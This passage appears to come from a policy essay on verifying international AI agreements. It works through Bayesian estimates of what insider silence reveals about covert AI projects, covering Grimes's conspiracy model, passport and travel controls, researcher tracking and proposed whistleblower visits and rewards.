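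If a verifier initially estimates a 20 percent chance of a covert project, then out of 100 similar countries, 20 would have one, and in 6 of those nobody would have spoken. Staff in the other 80 would be silent because they had no project to reveal. Of the 86 countries where staff were silent, 6 would have a project, so silence lowers the verifier's estimate from 20 percent to 7 percent.

If personnel controls cut r by 90 percent, to 0.0002, the chance of silence rises to 0.89. Nearly 18 of the 20 countries with a project would then be silent, and the estimate would fall only to 18 percent. The verifier would therefore learn very little from two years without an informant.

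A verifier who overlooked the controls would still calculate 7 percent and could relax inspections on the strength of it.

The rate of 0.002 matches the Manhattan Project's, but it probably overstates what a new verification body could detect, since that body would lack the network Soviet intelligence had. At the Soviet nuclear program's rate, the chance of silence would be 0.96 even without reducing the rate further, and the estimate would fall only to 19 percent.

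An r of 0.002 could mean that each year 2 percent of the people who know try to inform, half of those reach a listener, and the listener believes one in five. Vetting and penalties reduce the number who try, travel limits reduce the number who get through, and file monitoring reduces the number who bring convincing proof. Halving each of these three rates would cut r by almost 90 percent, so no single control has to be very effective.

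The formula also assumes that r stays the same from year to year, which is probably wrong. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers, with cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. At least 67 percent first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. If people tend to speak early or not at all, a fifth year of silence from the same staff adds less evidence than the first. New recruits and new discoveries would partly offset this decline.

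The sample can't be used to estimate r because it includes only people whose reports succeeded. It leaves out colleagues who knew and kept quiet, and whistleblowers whom everyone ignored. It does suggest that delay is normal, since half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation and more than 80 percent of the last reports went outside it.

### Grimes's model of conspiracies

The best-known estimates of r come from an attempt to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) gives the chance that a conspiracy of N people fails within t years as 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)), where p is the chance that any one member gives the secret away in a year, deliberately or by accident.

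In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Ross derives the inner part of the formula. If each person keeps the secret for a year with probability 1 − p, then all N people keep it with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

When N × p is small, the yearly probability of a leak is almost the same as N × p, and Grimes's formula gives the same answer as exp(−nrT). When N × p is larger, the answers differ because Grimes uses the yearly probability, which cannot exceed 1, where he should use the expected number of leaks per year, which can. His formula therefore gives a conspiracy of any size at least a 37 percent chance of surviving its first year. For the project with 300 people, it gives a 0.41 chance of two years' silence instead of 0.30. If people act independently, 0.30 is correct, because the probability that all 300 stay quiet is 0.55 for one year and 0.55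 × 0.55, or 0.30, for two.

Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders exposed. He assumed that by the time each one came out, the chance of exposure had reached at least one half.

| Scandal | People involved, at most | Years until exposure | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA internet surveillance (PRISM) | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 |
| Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
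| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

He then used the lowest leak rate, which favored the conspirators, and still found that a faked moon landing that needed all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95 percent chance of exposure within 3.7 years.

At the same rates, silence is strong evidence against a conspiracy of 400,000 people but very weak evidence against one of 300. For a project with 300 people over two years, the probability of silence is 0.998 at the lowest rate and 0.86 at the highest. Even at the highest rate, a verifier who initially saw a 20 percent chance that such a project existed would lower that estimate only to 18 percent.

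Critics have faulted both the data and the mathematics. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) objects that Grimes counted the staff of whole institutions instead of only the people who knew the secret. Grimes did this deliberately to get a lower bound on the rate, but the effect is large. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 employees had known enough about the surveillance program, the estimated rate would be 100 times higher, about 0.0004.

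Other problems bias the estimate in the opposite direction. All three secrets came out, and nobody can include secrets that are still kept. Hagen also argues that the Tuskegee study was unethical from its start in 1932, not just from 1947, when penicillin could have cured the men. Counting all 40 years would lower the Tuskegee rate by more than a third. Some of Hagen's other examples, about assassinations and vaccines, are disputed, but these objections do not depend on them.

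The mathematical fault concerned conspiracies whose membership shrinks over time. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader signing as nmrqip (2016) noticed that Grimes's curves for such cases rose and then fell, which would mean that an exposed secret could become secret again. Grimes (2016) replaced the equations in *Correction* and pointed out that his conclusions had assumed a constant number of people. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applied the corrected equations to a growing number of people, but reused the lowest rate from 2016 and added no new cases.

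The published estimates of r are based on three scandals and differ by a factor of 60. Grimes's formula shows how the size of a secret matters, but a verifier can't use it to decide which rate to use.

### False reports

The worked example assumes that nobody reports a project that does not exist. Silence would be equally strong evidence if there were a 10 percent chance of at least one false report over the two years, whether or not there is a project, because the chance of no false report would be 90 percent in both cases.

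A report, however, no longer proves anything by itself. Receiving at least one report raises the verifier's estimate from 20 percent to 65 percent without controls, but only to 34 percent with controls that cut r by 90 percent. Strict controls weaken the evidence from the reports that do arrive because a larger share of them will be false.

Baker and colleagues note that rewards for whistleblowers could tempt employees to invent allegations, and suggest paying only for reports that someone can confirm independently. Mulligan also warns of paid fabricators. A company or government could spread false reports too. A commenter on *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay about AI companies that might hide a period of very rapid progress, suggests that a company could stage fake leaks so often that people would stop believing genuine ones.

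If a verifier became so wary that it also dismissed half of the true reports, r would halve, and silence would lower the estimate only to 12 percent.

### Staff who influence one another

People in the same program do not decide independently whether to speak. They work for the same managers, hear the same rumours and see what happens to colleagues who do. One event, such as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, can lower r for everybody at once.

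The verifier may also not know whether the staff are frightened. Suppose it considers two possibilities equally likely: r is 0.0002 for everyone, or r is 0.0038 for everyone. The average is still 0.002, but the chance of silence rises from 0.30 to 0.49, and the estimate falls only to 11 percent. Silence is also evidence for the lower rate, so a verifier that hears nothing should suspect effective controls more than it did before.

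Close teams have a similar effect. If the 300 people belong to 30 teams of ten, and the members of each team always speak or keep quiet together, the project effectively has 30 possible informants. If each team is only as likely to speak as one person was, the chance of silence is 0.89, the same as under strict controls. But a team that discusses its worries might be more likely to speak than any of its members alone.

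Some evidence suggests that whistleblowing tends to cluster in certain organisations. In at least 67 percent of Beri and Baker's cases, the organisation had already had another whistleblower, and in at most 10 percent it had no others before or afterwards. Size must explain part of this, since most of the organisations had more than 10,000 employees. Still, a verifier shouldn't assume that staff at an organisation with no history of whistleblowers are as willing to speak as staff at one with several.

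### When controls fail and reports fail

Strict controls might make some people angrier and more willing to inform. Grimes considered an extreme case, in which conspirators kill or otherwise remove one another. He expected the survivors to panic and quarrel, which would make a leak more likely even though fewer people could leak. He had no data on how strong the effect would be, and dismissing an employee or holding a passport is much milder.

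Resentment would have to be very strong to cancel out effective controls. If controls remove 90 percent of the opportunities to inform but double people's willingness to try, r falls to a fifth of its original value, and silence lowers the estimate from 20 percent to 16 percent. Willingness would have to increase tenfold to restore r to its original value.

Retaliation also seems to deter people. In Beri and Baker's sample, employers retaliated against between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers, and fear of retaliation had discouraged more than 40 percent. Everyone in the sample spoke anyway, so the fear is probably at least as common among people who never did.

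More reassuringly for a verifier, one informant may be enough. Vladimir Pasechnik alone gave Britain and the United States enough information to demand access to Soviet laboratories. An employer who stops nine out of ten people from informing can still be exposed by the tenth, particularly in a large program. With 3,000 knowledgeable people and r, each person's annual chance of informing, cut to 0.0002, the chance of two years' silence is back to 0.30.

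One informant is enough only if the verifier believes that person and can act. Pasechnik's account supported suspicions that analysts already had. By contrast, American analysts had shipping papers for the calcium going to the Soviet uranium works and still did not change their forecast. If a verifier required two independent reports before raising an alarm, the chance of going two years without an alarm would rise from 0.30 to 0.66 in the original example, and would be 0.99 under strict controls.

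The scandals in Grimes's table show how long people can ignore a true report. According to Hagen, AT&T technician Mark Klein described in 2006 how the company cooperated with NSA surveillance, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm before Edward Snowden did. Prosecutors charged Drake. Snowden succeeded where they had failed because he brought documents. Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972, had also tried to expose it several times before.

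The public may also doubt a whistleblower because it has heard so many exaggerated claims about AI. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes a hypothetical researcher who announces that her company's AI is now greatly speeding up its research, which people might take for another exaggeration. A report that a model had caused actual harm would probably be more persuasive, and so would internal records, but file monitoring makes those records the hardest evidence for her to take.

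The model therefore has to count only reports that the verifier believed. Otherwise cases like Drake's will count as proof that secrets come out, even though his had little effect for years.

### Fewer people to ask

Much of the argument so far depends on n, the number of knowledgeable people, which AI is likely to reduce. If AI systems did most of the research, a project that now needs 300 such people might need 30. With r at 0.002, the chance of two years' silence would then be 0.89. The smaller staff would weaken the evidence as much as controls that cut r by 90 percent. With both the smaller staff and the controls, the chance of silence would be almost 0.99.

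An employer could also choose which 30 to keep. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes a company that replaces junior researchers with AI systems and moves them to other teams to avoid a noticeable wave of departures. It also uses AI to identify the employees most likely to inform and keep them off sensitive work. The company could watch the AI systems more closely than human staff, erase their memories and prevent them from leaving. The essay calls such a secret "somewhat unlikely", partly because the company would still have to pay for its computing power and conceal what it was for.

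Ross points out that arguments from silence cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. Until recently, such a group could not have run a leading AI project, which needed hundreds of skilled people. Automation could make even a very large project depend on only a few people.

If AI replaced the researchers, the project would still involve the leaders who ordered the violation and the people who built and ran the data centre. At a declared site, it might also need specialists in defeating the verifier's monitoring equipment. An academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students.

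These people are not good substitutes for the researchers. A maintenance worker may know where a building is without knowing what its chips are computing, in which case she should not be counted in n. Executives know much more, but they have more to lose because they approved the violation. Guilt does not always keep people quiet, since between 20 and 33 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had taken part in the wrongdoing, but most had not.

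A ban on the research could also change who stays. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level if an agreement made it illegal. The people still willing to do it would probably be those least troubled by breaking the agreement, so r would fall along with n.

Baker and colleagues mention one possible replacement for the missing human informants. States could require developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. Anyone running a covert project would want this training removed, but whoever removed it could become an informant.

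Automation may also shorten T. The essay on secret intelligence explosions suggests that the decisive period of AI research might last only a few months. If 30 people know about the program, r is 0.002 and they have six months to speak, the chance that anyone informs successfully is about 3 percent.

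## Whether the controls give a program away

A verifier that hears nothing from insiders can still study how their employer treats them. In 1942 Georgy Flerov inferred an American bomb project from missing physics papers, without speaking to anyone who worked on it. Personnel controls also leave traces, because the people under them have co-authors, relatives and would-be employers who may notice, though nearly all of these traces have ordinary explanations too.

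### Seven traces

| Trace | Who can see it, and how to collect it | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Refused conference trips | Organisers and co-authors abroad; compare the announced speakers with those who came | Visa trouble, cost, illness |
| Researchers who stop publishing or vanish from staff pages | Anyone; save dated copies of the pages and follow each author's papers | A new job, product work, parental leave, a company protecting its methods |
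| Job advertisements requiring clearances | Anyone; save the advertisements and count them by employer and town | An ordinary government contract |
| Recruiters told to stay away | Recruiters and rival companies; interview them | An employer afraid of losing staff |
| Limits on relatives | The family, and friends or universities abroad who expected a visit; ask them | Fear that the researcher will emigrate, or a corruption inquiry |
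| New rules in official gazettes | Anyone who reads the language | Fraud, smuggling, or a campaign against foreign influence |
| Complaints to journalists | Anyone, once a newspaper prints them | A pay dispute, or a rival spreading rumours |

Gazettes are the easiest source to collect. HRIC published an analysis of China's 2026 border rules within four days of their announcement. But a new rule canformalize an existing practice. BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) quotes Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of Taiwan's council for mainland affairs, who said the rules "legalize" border controls that previously had no legal basis. If he is right, a verifier that relied on the gazette would date the controls too late.

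Scientific papers are also public. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, systematically collects them, and Scher thinks a verifier could do the same for AI. He expects this to work against people who break the rules without really hiding, for example by publishing banned research for ideological reasons. To find a covert project, the verifier would have to notice that papers had stopped appearing, as Flerov did. That is harder in AI than it was in wartime physics because Google DeepMind already holds back strategically important papers for commercial reasons, so missing papers might have nothing to do with a secret government program.

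A name can disappear from a conference program for reasons unrelated to technology. HRIC describes the case of Yang Fenggang, a sociologist of religion at Purdue University, who was due to give a keynote speech in Houston in the summer of 2026. The organisers withdrew the invitation shortly before the event. Their chairman had told Yang that he was approached in Shanghai by two Chinese officials who wanted Yang's name off the agenda. Software that compared programs with attendance lists would record Yang's absence but not the reason for it.

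Job advertisements are most useful for revealing locations. If a contractor advertised for engineers with security clearances to run a large computing cluster in a town with no known data centre, a verifier would know where to look next. A careful employer could avoid this by recruiting through personal contacts.

Evidence from recruiters, relatives and complaints depends on somebody talking, so controls can suppress evidence that they exist. If an employer forbids an engineer to speak to foreigners, she can't easily tell them about the ban. Outsiders know about DeepSeek's passport rule only because people familiar with the company spoke to reporters.

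### What a held passport is worth as evidence

Suppose a verifier believes that 20 of 100 AI companies are hiding a project. Suppose also that 90 percent of the companies hiding a project hold their researchers' passports, and that 30 percent of the others do. These figures are invented for illustration.

Of the 20 companies with a project, 18 (90 percent) hold passports, as do 24 (30 percent) of the 80 without one, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Of the 42 companies that hold passports, 18 have a project, so discovering that a company holds them raises the verifier's estimate that it is hiding a project from 20 percent to about 43 percent.

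If a general government rule puts 85 percent of innocent companies under the same control, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.06. Passports are then in custody at 68 of the 80 innocent companies, and the estimated chance that a company holding them has a program is 18 in 86, or about 21 percent. The verifier learns almost nothing from the control, although the company treats its staff exactly as before.

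The verifier must also account for the absence of informants. For a project known to 300 people, strict controls raised the chance of going two years without an informant to 0.89. If passport custody is part of such a system, about 16 of the 18 guilty companies that hold passports will have produced no informant. Neither will any of the 24 innocent companies that hold passports, assuming nobody makes a false report. Of the 40 passport-holding companies with no informant, 16, or 40 percent, would therefore be guilty.

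| | 30% of innocent companies hold passports | 85% of innocent companies hold passports |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before any evidence | 20% | 20% |
| After finding passport custody | 43% | 21% |
| After finding custody and hearing nothing for two years | 40% | 19% |
| After establishing that there is no custody | 3% | 14% |

In the third row, a verifier could easily mistakenly use 0.30, the chance of silence for staff who are free to talk. It would then get 18 percent and conclude that the company was slightly less suspicious than average. Held passports should make the verifier more suspicious and less reassured by silence.

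The last row shows that the absence of controls can be stronger evidence than their presence. If custody is rare among innocent companies but nearly universal among guilty ones, a company that lets its researchers travel freely is probably innocent. A general rule also removes most of that reassurance.

These calculations assume that the verifier knows whether a company holds passports, but in practice it may know only what reporters have printed. Suppose reporters learn of half the cases at innocent companies but only a fifth of those at companies with a covert project, where staff are more frightened. The press would then report passport custody at 12 innocent companies and, on average, 3.6 guilty ones, so a press report would raise the estimate only to 23 percent. Famous companies attract more reporters, which biases the sample further.

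### DeepSeek in 2025

The Information's March 2025 report looks like strong evidence if one compares DeepSeek with private companies in general, which seldom restricted travel. If only one innocent private company in 20 held passports, the likelihood ratio in the example would be 18, and the estimate would rise from 20 percent to 82 percent.

But most private companies are a poor comparison, because DeepSeek had just released a model that drew worldwide attention. By March 2025, rivals had strong reasons to hire its researchers and question them about their methods. A better comparison would be with innocent companies that had suddenly become famous and strategically important. If 80 percent of those would have collected passports, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1 and the estimate rises only to 22 percent. Nobody can measure the true share, because in China at that time the group consisted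 of little more than DeepSeek.

The narrower comparison seems right. Outsiders already knew from R1's success that DeepSeek mattered, and that success also provided an ordinary motive for the controls and could explain their timing.

DeepSeek had published a paper on R1 and released the model's weights, so if holding passports made sense, the staff presumably knew valuable things that the company had not published. The screening of investors also indicated that the provincial government was directly interested in the company. An intelligence analyst could reasonably have given DeepSeek more attention after reading the report. But every leading AI developer has unpublished methods and plans for its next model, so the report was evidence of trade secrets and official interest, and only very weak evidence of a covert project.

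### After the rules of 2026

The Chinese government's wider controls have made this kind of evidence weaker still. If a foreign intelligence service finds out that an engineer at Alibaba needs permission to travel, it now learns mainly that officials consider her important. Her employer may not have asked for the restriction and may have nothing unusual to hide.

The controls do not cover everyone, and officials choose people individually, so in principle their choices are informative. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that agencies told prominent start-up founders and the heads of strategically important companies, among others, about the wider restrictions. Outsiders already knew that these people mattered. A restriction on an unknown 26-year-old who had published nothing for a year would be more revealing, because officials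 must have had some reason to think her important. But the list is secret, and reporters are much less likely to hear about her than about a famous founder.

Finding passport custody at a private AI company other than DeepSeek would still give a verifier some evidence, unless officials start asking companies to collect passports to enforce the approval rule. If private companies copied the state-owned companies' practice of holding passports, custody would become as uninformative as approval.

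A Chinese covert project might well be at a state institute or military laboratory rather than a private company, and travel limits are routine at such places. BNN Bloomberg links a 2023 tightening of the limits on state employees to a campaign against foreign influence. A verifier could therefore confirm that every researcher at such an institute needed permission to travel and still have no reason to think a covert project was more likely.

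Concern about losing technology is enough to explain all four controls that China reportedly introduced between March and September 2026, though the tightening could also be a sign that it has started a secret program. The attempted sale of Manus to Meta gave officials an obvious reason for that concern, whether or not it prompted the travel rules. Trivium, a consultancy quoted by ABC News, interpreted the border rules as a sign of how seriously China takes "the transfer of key tech and technical knowledge".

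Publishing a decree would also be an odd way to protect a new secret program. The decree attracted weeks of foreign press coverage and alarmed ordinary travellers, when officials could have quietly restricted the few hundred people involved. The 2026 controls would help to hide a covert project, but they are therefore weak evidence that one exists.

### Sudden and selective changes

A change can be stronger evidence than a long-standing practice. If a company starts collecting employees' passports, something probably happened shortly before to prompt it, whereas a policy in place since 2015 cannot be a response to a project that began last month.

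Suppose 2 percent of innocent companies start holding passports in any given quarter, compared with 20 percent of companies that have just started a covert project. The likelihood ratio is then 10, compared with 3 in the earlier example. But the verifier must use a lower starting estimate, because a project is less likely to have begun this quarter than to exist at all. If the chance that one has just begun is 2 percent, seeing the new control raises it to 17 percent. That would justify a closer look, but about five out of six such companies would have no new project.

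A sudden tightening of personnel controls is not useful evidence of a strategic program when an ordinary event explains it. DeepSeek's passport rule appeared within weeks of R1's success, and a company might also tighten its rules after a theft or a failed merger. A national rule takes effect at many companies on the same day, so its timing is not evidence about any one of them.

Selective changes are harder to explain away. If a company restricts all its senior staff, it may only be worried that rivals will hire them. If it restricts 15 people who work on spreading training runs across distant sites, but lets the better-known designers of its commercial model travel freely, fear of poaching is a less convincing explanation. If specialists from four competing companies all stopped publishing in the same month, no single employer's policy could account for it. Flerov's evidence was of this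 kind, because a whole subject had disappeared from the journals.

To recognise such a pattern, the verifier needs to know what was normal beforehand. It would have to start saving staff pages, conference programs and job advertisements years before it needed them, ideally before anyone signed an agreement and had a reason to remove revealing information.

### Proposals to track the experts

Some researchers think verifiers should also monitor the experts themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that hundreds to thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacturing. It proposes confirming that they are not working on covert national projects, but leaves open how to do so. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, only two of eight detailed proposals for AI agreements include monitoring where researchers work, and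 Scher co-wrote both of those proposals.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove to outsiders what the chip has been doing. They expect countries that rely on such chips to keep spying on one another. Among other measures, they suggest that intelligence agencies watch a rival's AI researchers for significant changes in behaviour that might indicate work on a secret project. Scher adds that financial intelligence might reveal unusual hiring.

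The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a more open approach, in which governments would identify fields close to the banned research and build relationships with the people who work in them. According to the commentary, it may be feasible to track a significant fraction of top researchers because there are so few of them. By its estimate, the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. By comparison, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

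A verifier could begin with public information. It might list everyone who has written an important paper in the past five years and check every few months where they work, what they have published and whether they have spoken publicly. It would flag anyone who has disappeared from public view and try to find out why.

How well tracking works depends on how many people are on the list. Suppose a covert project employs 100 researchers, and over a year tracking flags 80 percent of them and 5 percent of people who aren't involved. The real rate of false flags is probably higher, since people often change jobs, fall ill or lose interest in publishing.

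| People tracked | Project members on the list | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged person is in the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 critical researchers | 40 | 32 | 18 | 64% |
| 5,000 technical staff | 100 | 80 | 245 | 25% |
| 70,000 conference attendees | 100 | 80 | 3,495 | 2% |

The short list gives the most accurate results but misses 60 of the 100 members. It would also be the easiest to evade, because the project could recruit capable people who were not yet well known, as the Manhattan Project did with Theodore Hall, who joined as a teenager.

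All these percentages assume that a project exists. If the chance of that is only 20 percent, someone flagged from the list of 5,000 has about a 6 percent chance of belonging to one. Such a flag could justify reading her recent papers, but not accusing her.

The verifier could look at the total number of flags instead of at individuals. It would expect about 250 flags a year from the 5,000 staff without a project and about 325 with one. Chance alone would usually move the total by only about 15, so 325 would stand out. But the total would also reach 325 if the share of innocent people who drop out of sight rose from 5 percent to 6.5 percent, which one large company could cause by taking down its staff page.

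Groups of flagged people are more informative than the total number flagged. If 30 of them had worked on the same problem and moved to the same city, the verifier could look there for a building with an unexplained power supply. Baker and colleagues similarly consider social media posts and news reports especially useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. An inspection can also clear the flagged people, which more tracking may never do.

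Tracking researchers will become less useful as AI systems take over research, because AI systems do not leave signs such as declined conference invitations or names missing from staff pages. Scher points out that AI systems are also trivial to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware.

### Harm to innocent researchers

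In the middle row of the table, the verifier wrongly flags 245 people in a year. Most might never find out, but an investigation can seriously harm a person even if it ends without a conviction. In January 2021 American agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, and prosecutors accused him of hiding his connections to China from a government funding agency. They dropped the charges a year later.

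For a researcher in China, the danger might come from her own government. Suppose she stopped publishing to look after a sick parent, and a foreign official asked her former co-authors where she had gone. Chinese security officers who learned of the enquiry could suspect her of contact with a foreign intelligence service. They might question her or refuse her permission for her next trip, and the refusal would look to the verifier like more evidence of secret work.

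The tracking records would be sensitive because a hostile intelligence service could use them to find where thousands of valuable people live and work. Governments have trouble protecting such records. HRIC describes a 2026 leak from a Chinese system that had tracked more than 700 foreign residents. Greg Walton, a Canadian investigator, pointed out that each additional surveillance platform creates more places where someone could copy or expose personal data.

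No calculation can settle how many false alarms are acceptable. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) compares AI verification with the negotiations on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union offered three visits a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to tolerate. The governments failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Governments that wanted to track AI researchers would face a similar argument over how many people a verifier could investigate and what evidence it would have to present first.

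Daley also warns that better analysis can make states less willing to cooperate. An analyst who combined hiring and publication records with power use and satellite images might learn a laboratory's development schedule as well as whether it was obeying the agreement. A government that feared this would release less information, and the verifier would then have more doubt and a reason to ask for more access. Personnel controls could become part of the same cycle. If foreign agencies openly watched AI researchers, honest companies would have more reason to restrict travel and take down staff pages, and those traces would become even weaker evidence.

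### How a careful program would behave

The managers of a covert project could read the same proposals as the verifier. They would leave recruits on their old employer's staff page and payroll, and have them publish a backlog of harmless results, which AI systems could help to write. They would send a few trusted people to conferences and recruit others who had never appeared on anyone's list. Biopreparat similarly mixed legitimate biology with weapons work. Aarne and Petrie's method would then fail, because it depends on researchers visibly changing their behaviour.

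But this disguise is risky for the project, because staff who behave normally can also inform on it. In the example with 300 insiders, the chance that somebody would inform successfully within two years was 11 percent under strict controls and 70 percent without them. Managers would have to either keep controls that a verifier might notice or give staff freedoms that make informing easier. Watching for traces is therefore useful even if it never catches anyone, because it makes silencing staff riskier.

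The choice is easier for a small project. A group of 30 insiders would probably stay silent for two years even without controls, so the managers could let everyone keep their passports. They could also use controls that outsiders rarely see, such as logging file access or choosing people with strong reasons to stay loyal.

A government can avoid the choice by applying the same visible controls to everyone in the field. Its covert researchers and their honest colleagues would then all need permission to travel, so a verifier could not use that rule to tell them apart.

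## Proposals to keep insiders able to talk under an AI agreement

If a government requires travel approval for its whole AI workforce, a verifier can learn little from the controls or from the staff's silence. An agreement could instead require each side to give its employees a safe way to talk. Baker and colleagues describe how this might work through regular visits to a building that the verifier secures.

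### A short visit to an office nearby

The agreement would require each AI developer to periodically send its relevant employees to the verifier's building, which could be an ordinary office near the developer's own. The verifier would control who enters and what equipment is inside, keeping out the hidden cameras and compromised computers that make encrypted messages unsafe. All visits would last the same amount of time so that employers couldn't use visit length to identify employees who had a lot to report.

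A visit could go roughly like this:

1. The developer loads some of its declarations onto a personal computer. They might include its training code and a breakdown of how it divided computing power among its projects.
2. The employee reads the declarations that concern her own work. A representative from each side supervises her, but neither can see the screen or keyboard. The verifier knows that she has read the files, and the developer knows that the verifier has not.
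3. The verifier takes a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Comparing it with the hash of the developer's other declarations shows whether staff and inspectors received the same version.
4. The employee tells the verifier whether the declarations match what she knows.

During such a visit, the engineer who noticed a single job running for seven weeks could compare it with her employer's declaration. Inspectors could then look for the proof themselves, so she would not have to carry documents past the guards or copy a file from a monitored laptop.

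Both sides would agree beforehand on what an insider may disclose. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing a general description of the violation and enough information to investigate it, but no digital copies of models, data or code. The two sides could also agree on what the verifier may ask, so that staff could tell the developer if the verifier pressed them for trade secrets.

That last safeguard gives the developer a reason to question everyone who comes back. The engineer would then have to lie to a security officer about her visit. A Chinese executive returning from America in 2025 faced similar questioning and had to account for whom he had met. The agreement could let employees complain about the verifier but forbid employers from interrogating them, although outsiders would struggle to enforce that ban.

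Withholding passports would matter much less if insiders could talk to a verifier without going abroad. Vladimir Pasechnik had to wait for a trip to France, but he might have talked years earlier if there had been a verifier's office in Leningrad. Compulsory visits would also have protected someone like Joseph Rotblat, whose meetings in Santa Fe gave security officers something to hold against him.

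### Getting the right people into the room

The developer chooses whom to send, so it could leave out the people who know most. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could look up researchers' publications and social media, test whether each visitor has the knowledge the job requires, and compare the number of people in a role with what is normal elsewhere. Any visitor could also report that a colleague is missing or has been replaced by a stranger.

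Sending every employee on a visit may be impractical at the largest companies. TSMC, which makes most of the advanced AI chips, and Amazon's cloud business each have about 100,000 employees. Limiting visits to the most relevant staff would save time but miss some witnesses. A warehouse worker whom nobody watches closely could still report through an anonymous internet channel.

None of these measures reaches the staff of a project that the verifier doesn't know about. The verifier could directly approach some likely participants, such as hardware security researchers, whom a violator might need to defeat monitoring equipment. One academic told Baker and colleagues that perhaps a handful of American groups do very good work on attacking hardware, and that they know one another. Another counted at least 200 serious researchers in Europe. A verifier could probably find most of the leading researchers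 and offer them a chance to talk, but a government could also train people who had never published.

To involve more staff, Scher also proposes that developers periodically submit statements from five or more employees in different divisions, each asserting that no banned research is under way or planned. Having to sign a false statement might trouble someone who would otherwise have kept quiet. But the employer can see who refuses to sign, whereas equal visits hide who has spoken. An employee who doesn't know about a banned project could also sign honestly.

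### Why a small loyal group could still keep the secret

Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programs would work, because that depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. A government might divide the work so finely, and choose people so carefully, that everyone who understood the violation would lie about it.

A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that under strict controls, 1 percent of the people who know about a project try to inform each year. A quarter of them reach a listener, who believes one in ten of those. Now suppose that visits allow everyone who tries to inform to reach the verifier, and that comparing declarations raises the share it believes to one in two. The verifier initially estimates a 20 percent chance that a project exists.

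| | People who know | Share who try each year | Chance that nobody informs in two years | Verifier's estimate after hearing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict controls, no visits | 300 | 1% | 0.86 | 18% |
| Strict controls with visits | 300 | 1% | 0.05 | 1% |
| Small, carefully chosen group with visits | 30 | 0.2% | 0.94 | 19% |

These figures are invented, but they suggest that visits could make silence informative again in a large project, even if the employer keeps its other controls. Visits do very little for a group of 30 whom the employer selected for loyalty, because they help people who want to talk, and vetting keeps such people off the project.

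Visits would also fail completely if the verifier never met the 30. The third row assumes that it does.

### Money and a way out

Scher lists 28 ways to verify research restrictions. Eight are aimed at covert projects, and whistleblowers come first in his rough order of priority for these. He proposes paying them, following the example of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects because of their reports. The SEC has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues put the awards for 2023 alone at $600 million, which implies fines of at least $2 billion. In the commentary in their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues also consider paying whistleblowers.

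The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the fines it collects. That formula would not transfer easily, because a covert government project may never pay a fine. A verifier would need its own fund and a fixed scale of payments. The sums might have to be large, because many AI employees have shares to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing his when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. A reward would also be dangerous to spend where banks report unusual deposits to a security service. Spending can also raise suspicion at work, as Aldrich Ames's did with a colleague.

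A reward is therefore worth more to someone who can leave. Baker and colleagues list asylum or refugee status among possible incentives, and Scher extends it to the whistleblower's family. Including the family is sensible because Heinz Barwich coordinated his defection with his wife's escape. But an offer of asylum in Canada is of little use to an engineer's husband and son if they need permission to leave Hangzhou, as some relatives of Chinese AI staff now reportedly do.

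The nearby office eases this problem slightly. She could report the violation and stay in her job while the family waited for a plausible reason to travel. Meanwhile the verifier would have to delay its inspection or find another pretext for it, and the project would continue.

### A rule on exit bans

An agreement could limit the use of exit bans on AI staff or require governments to declare them. Neither Baker and colleagues' whistleblower design nor Scher's list of 28 mechanisms includes such a rule. It is an inference from two principles they mention. Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 forbade each side to interfere with the other's means of monitoring, such as satellites. Baker and colleagues observe that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

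China and the United States seem unlikely to accept a complete prohibition on travel restrictions. China has just expanded its grounds for exit bans, and the United States requires people with clearances to ask permission before they travel. Both would want exceptions for criminal suspects, which a government could abuse by inventing a criminal case.

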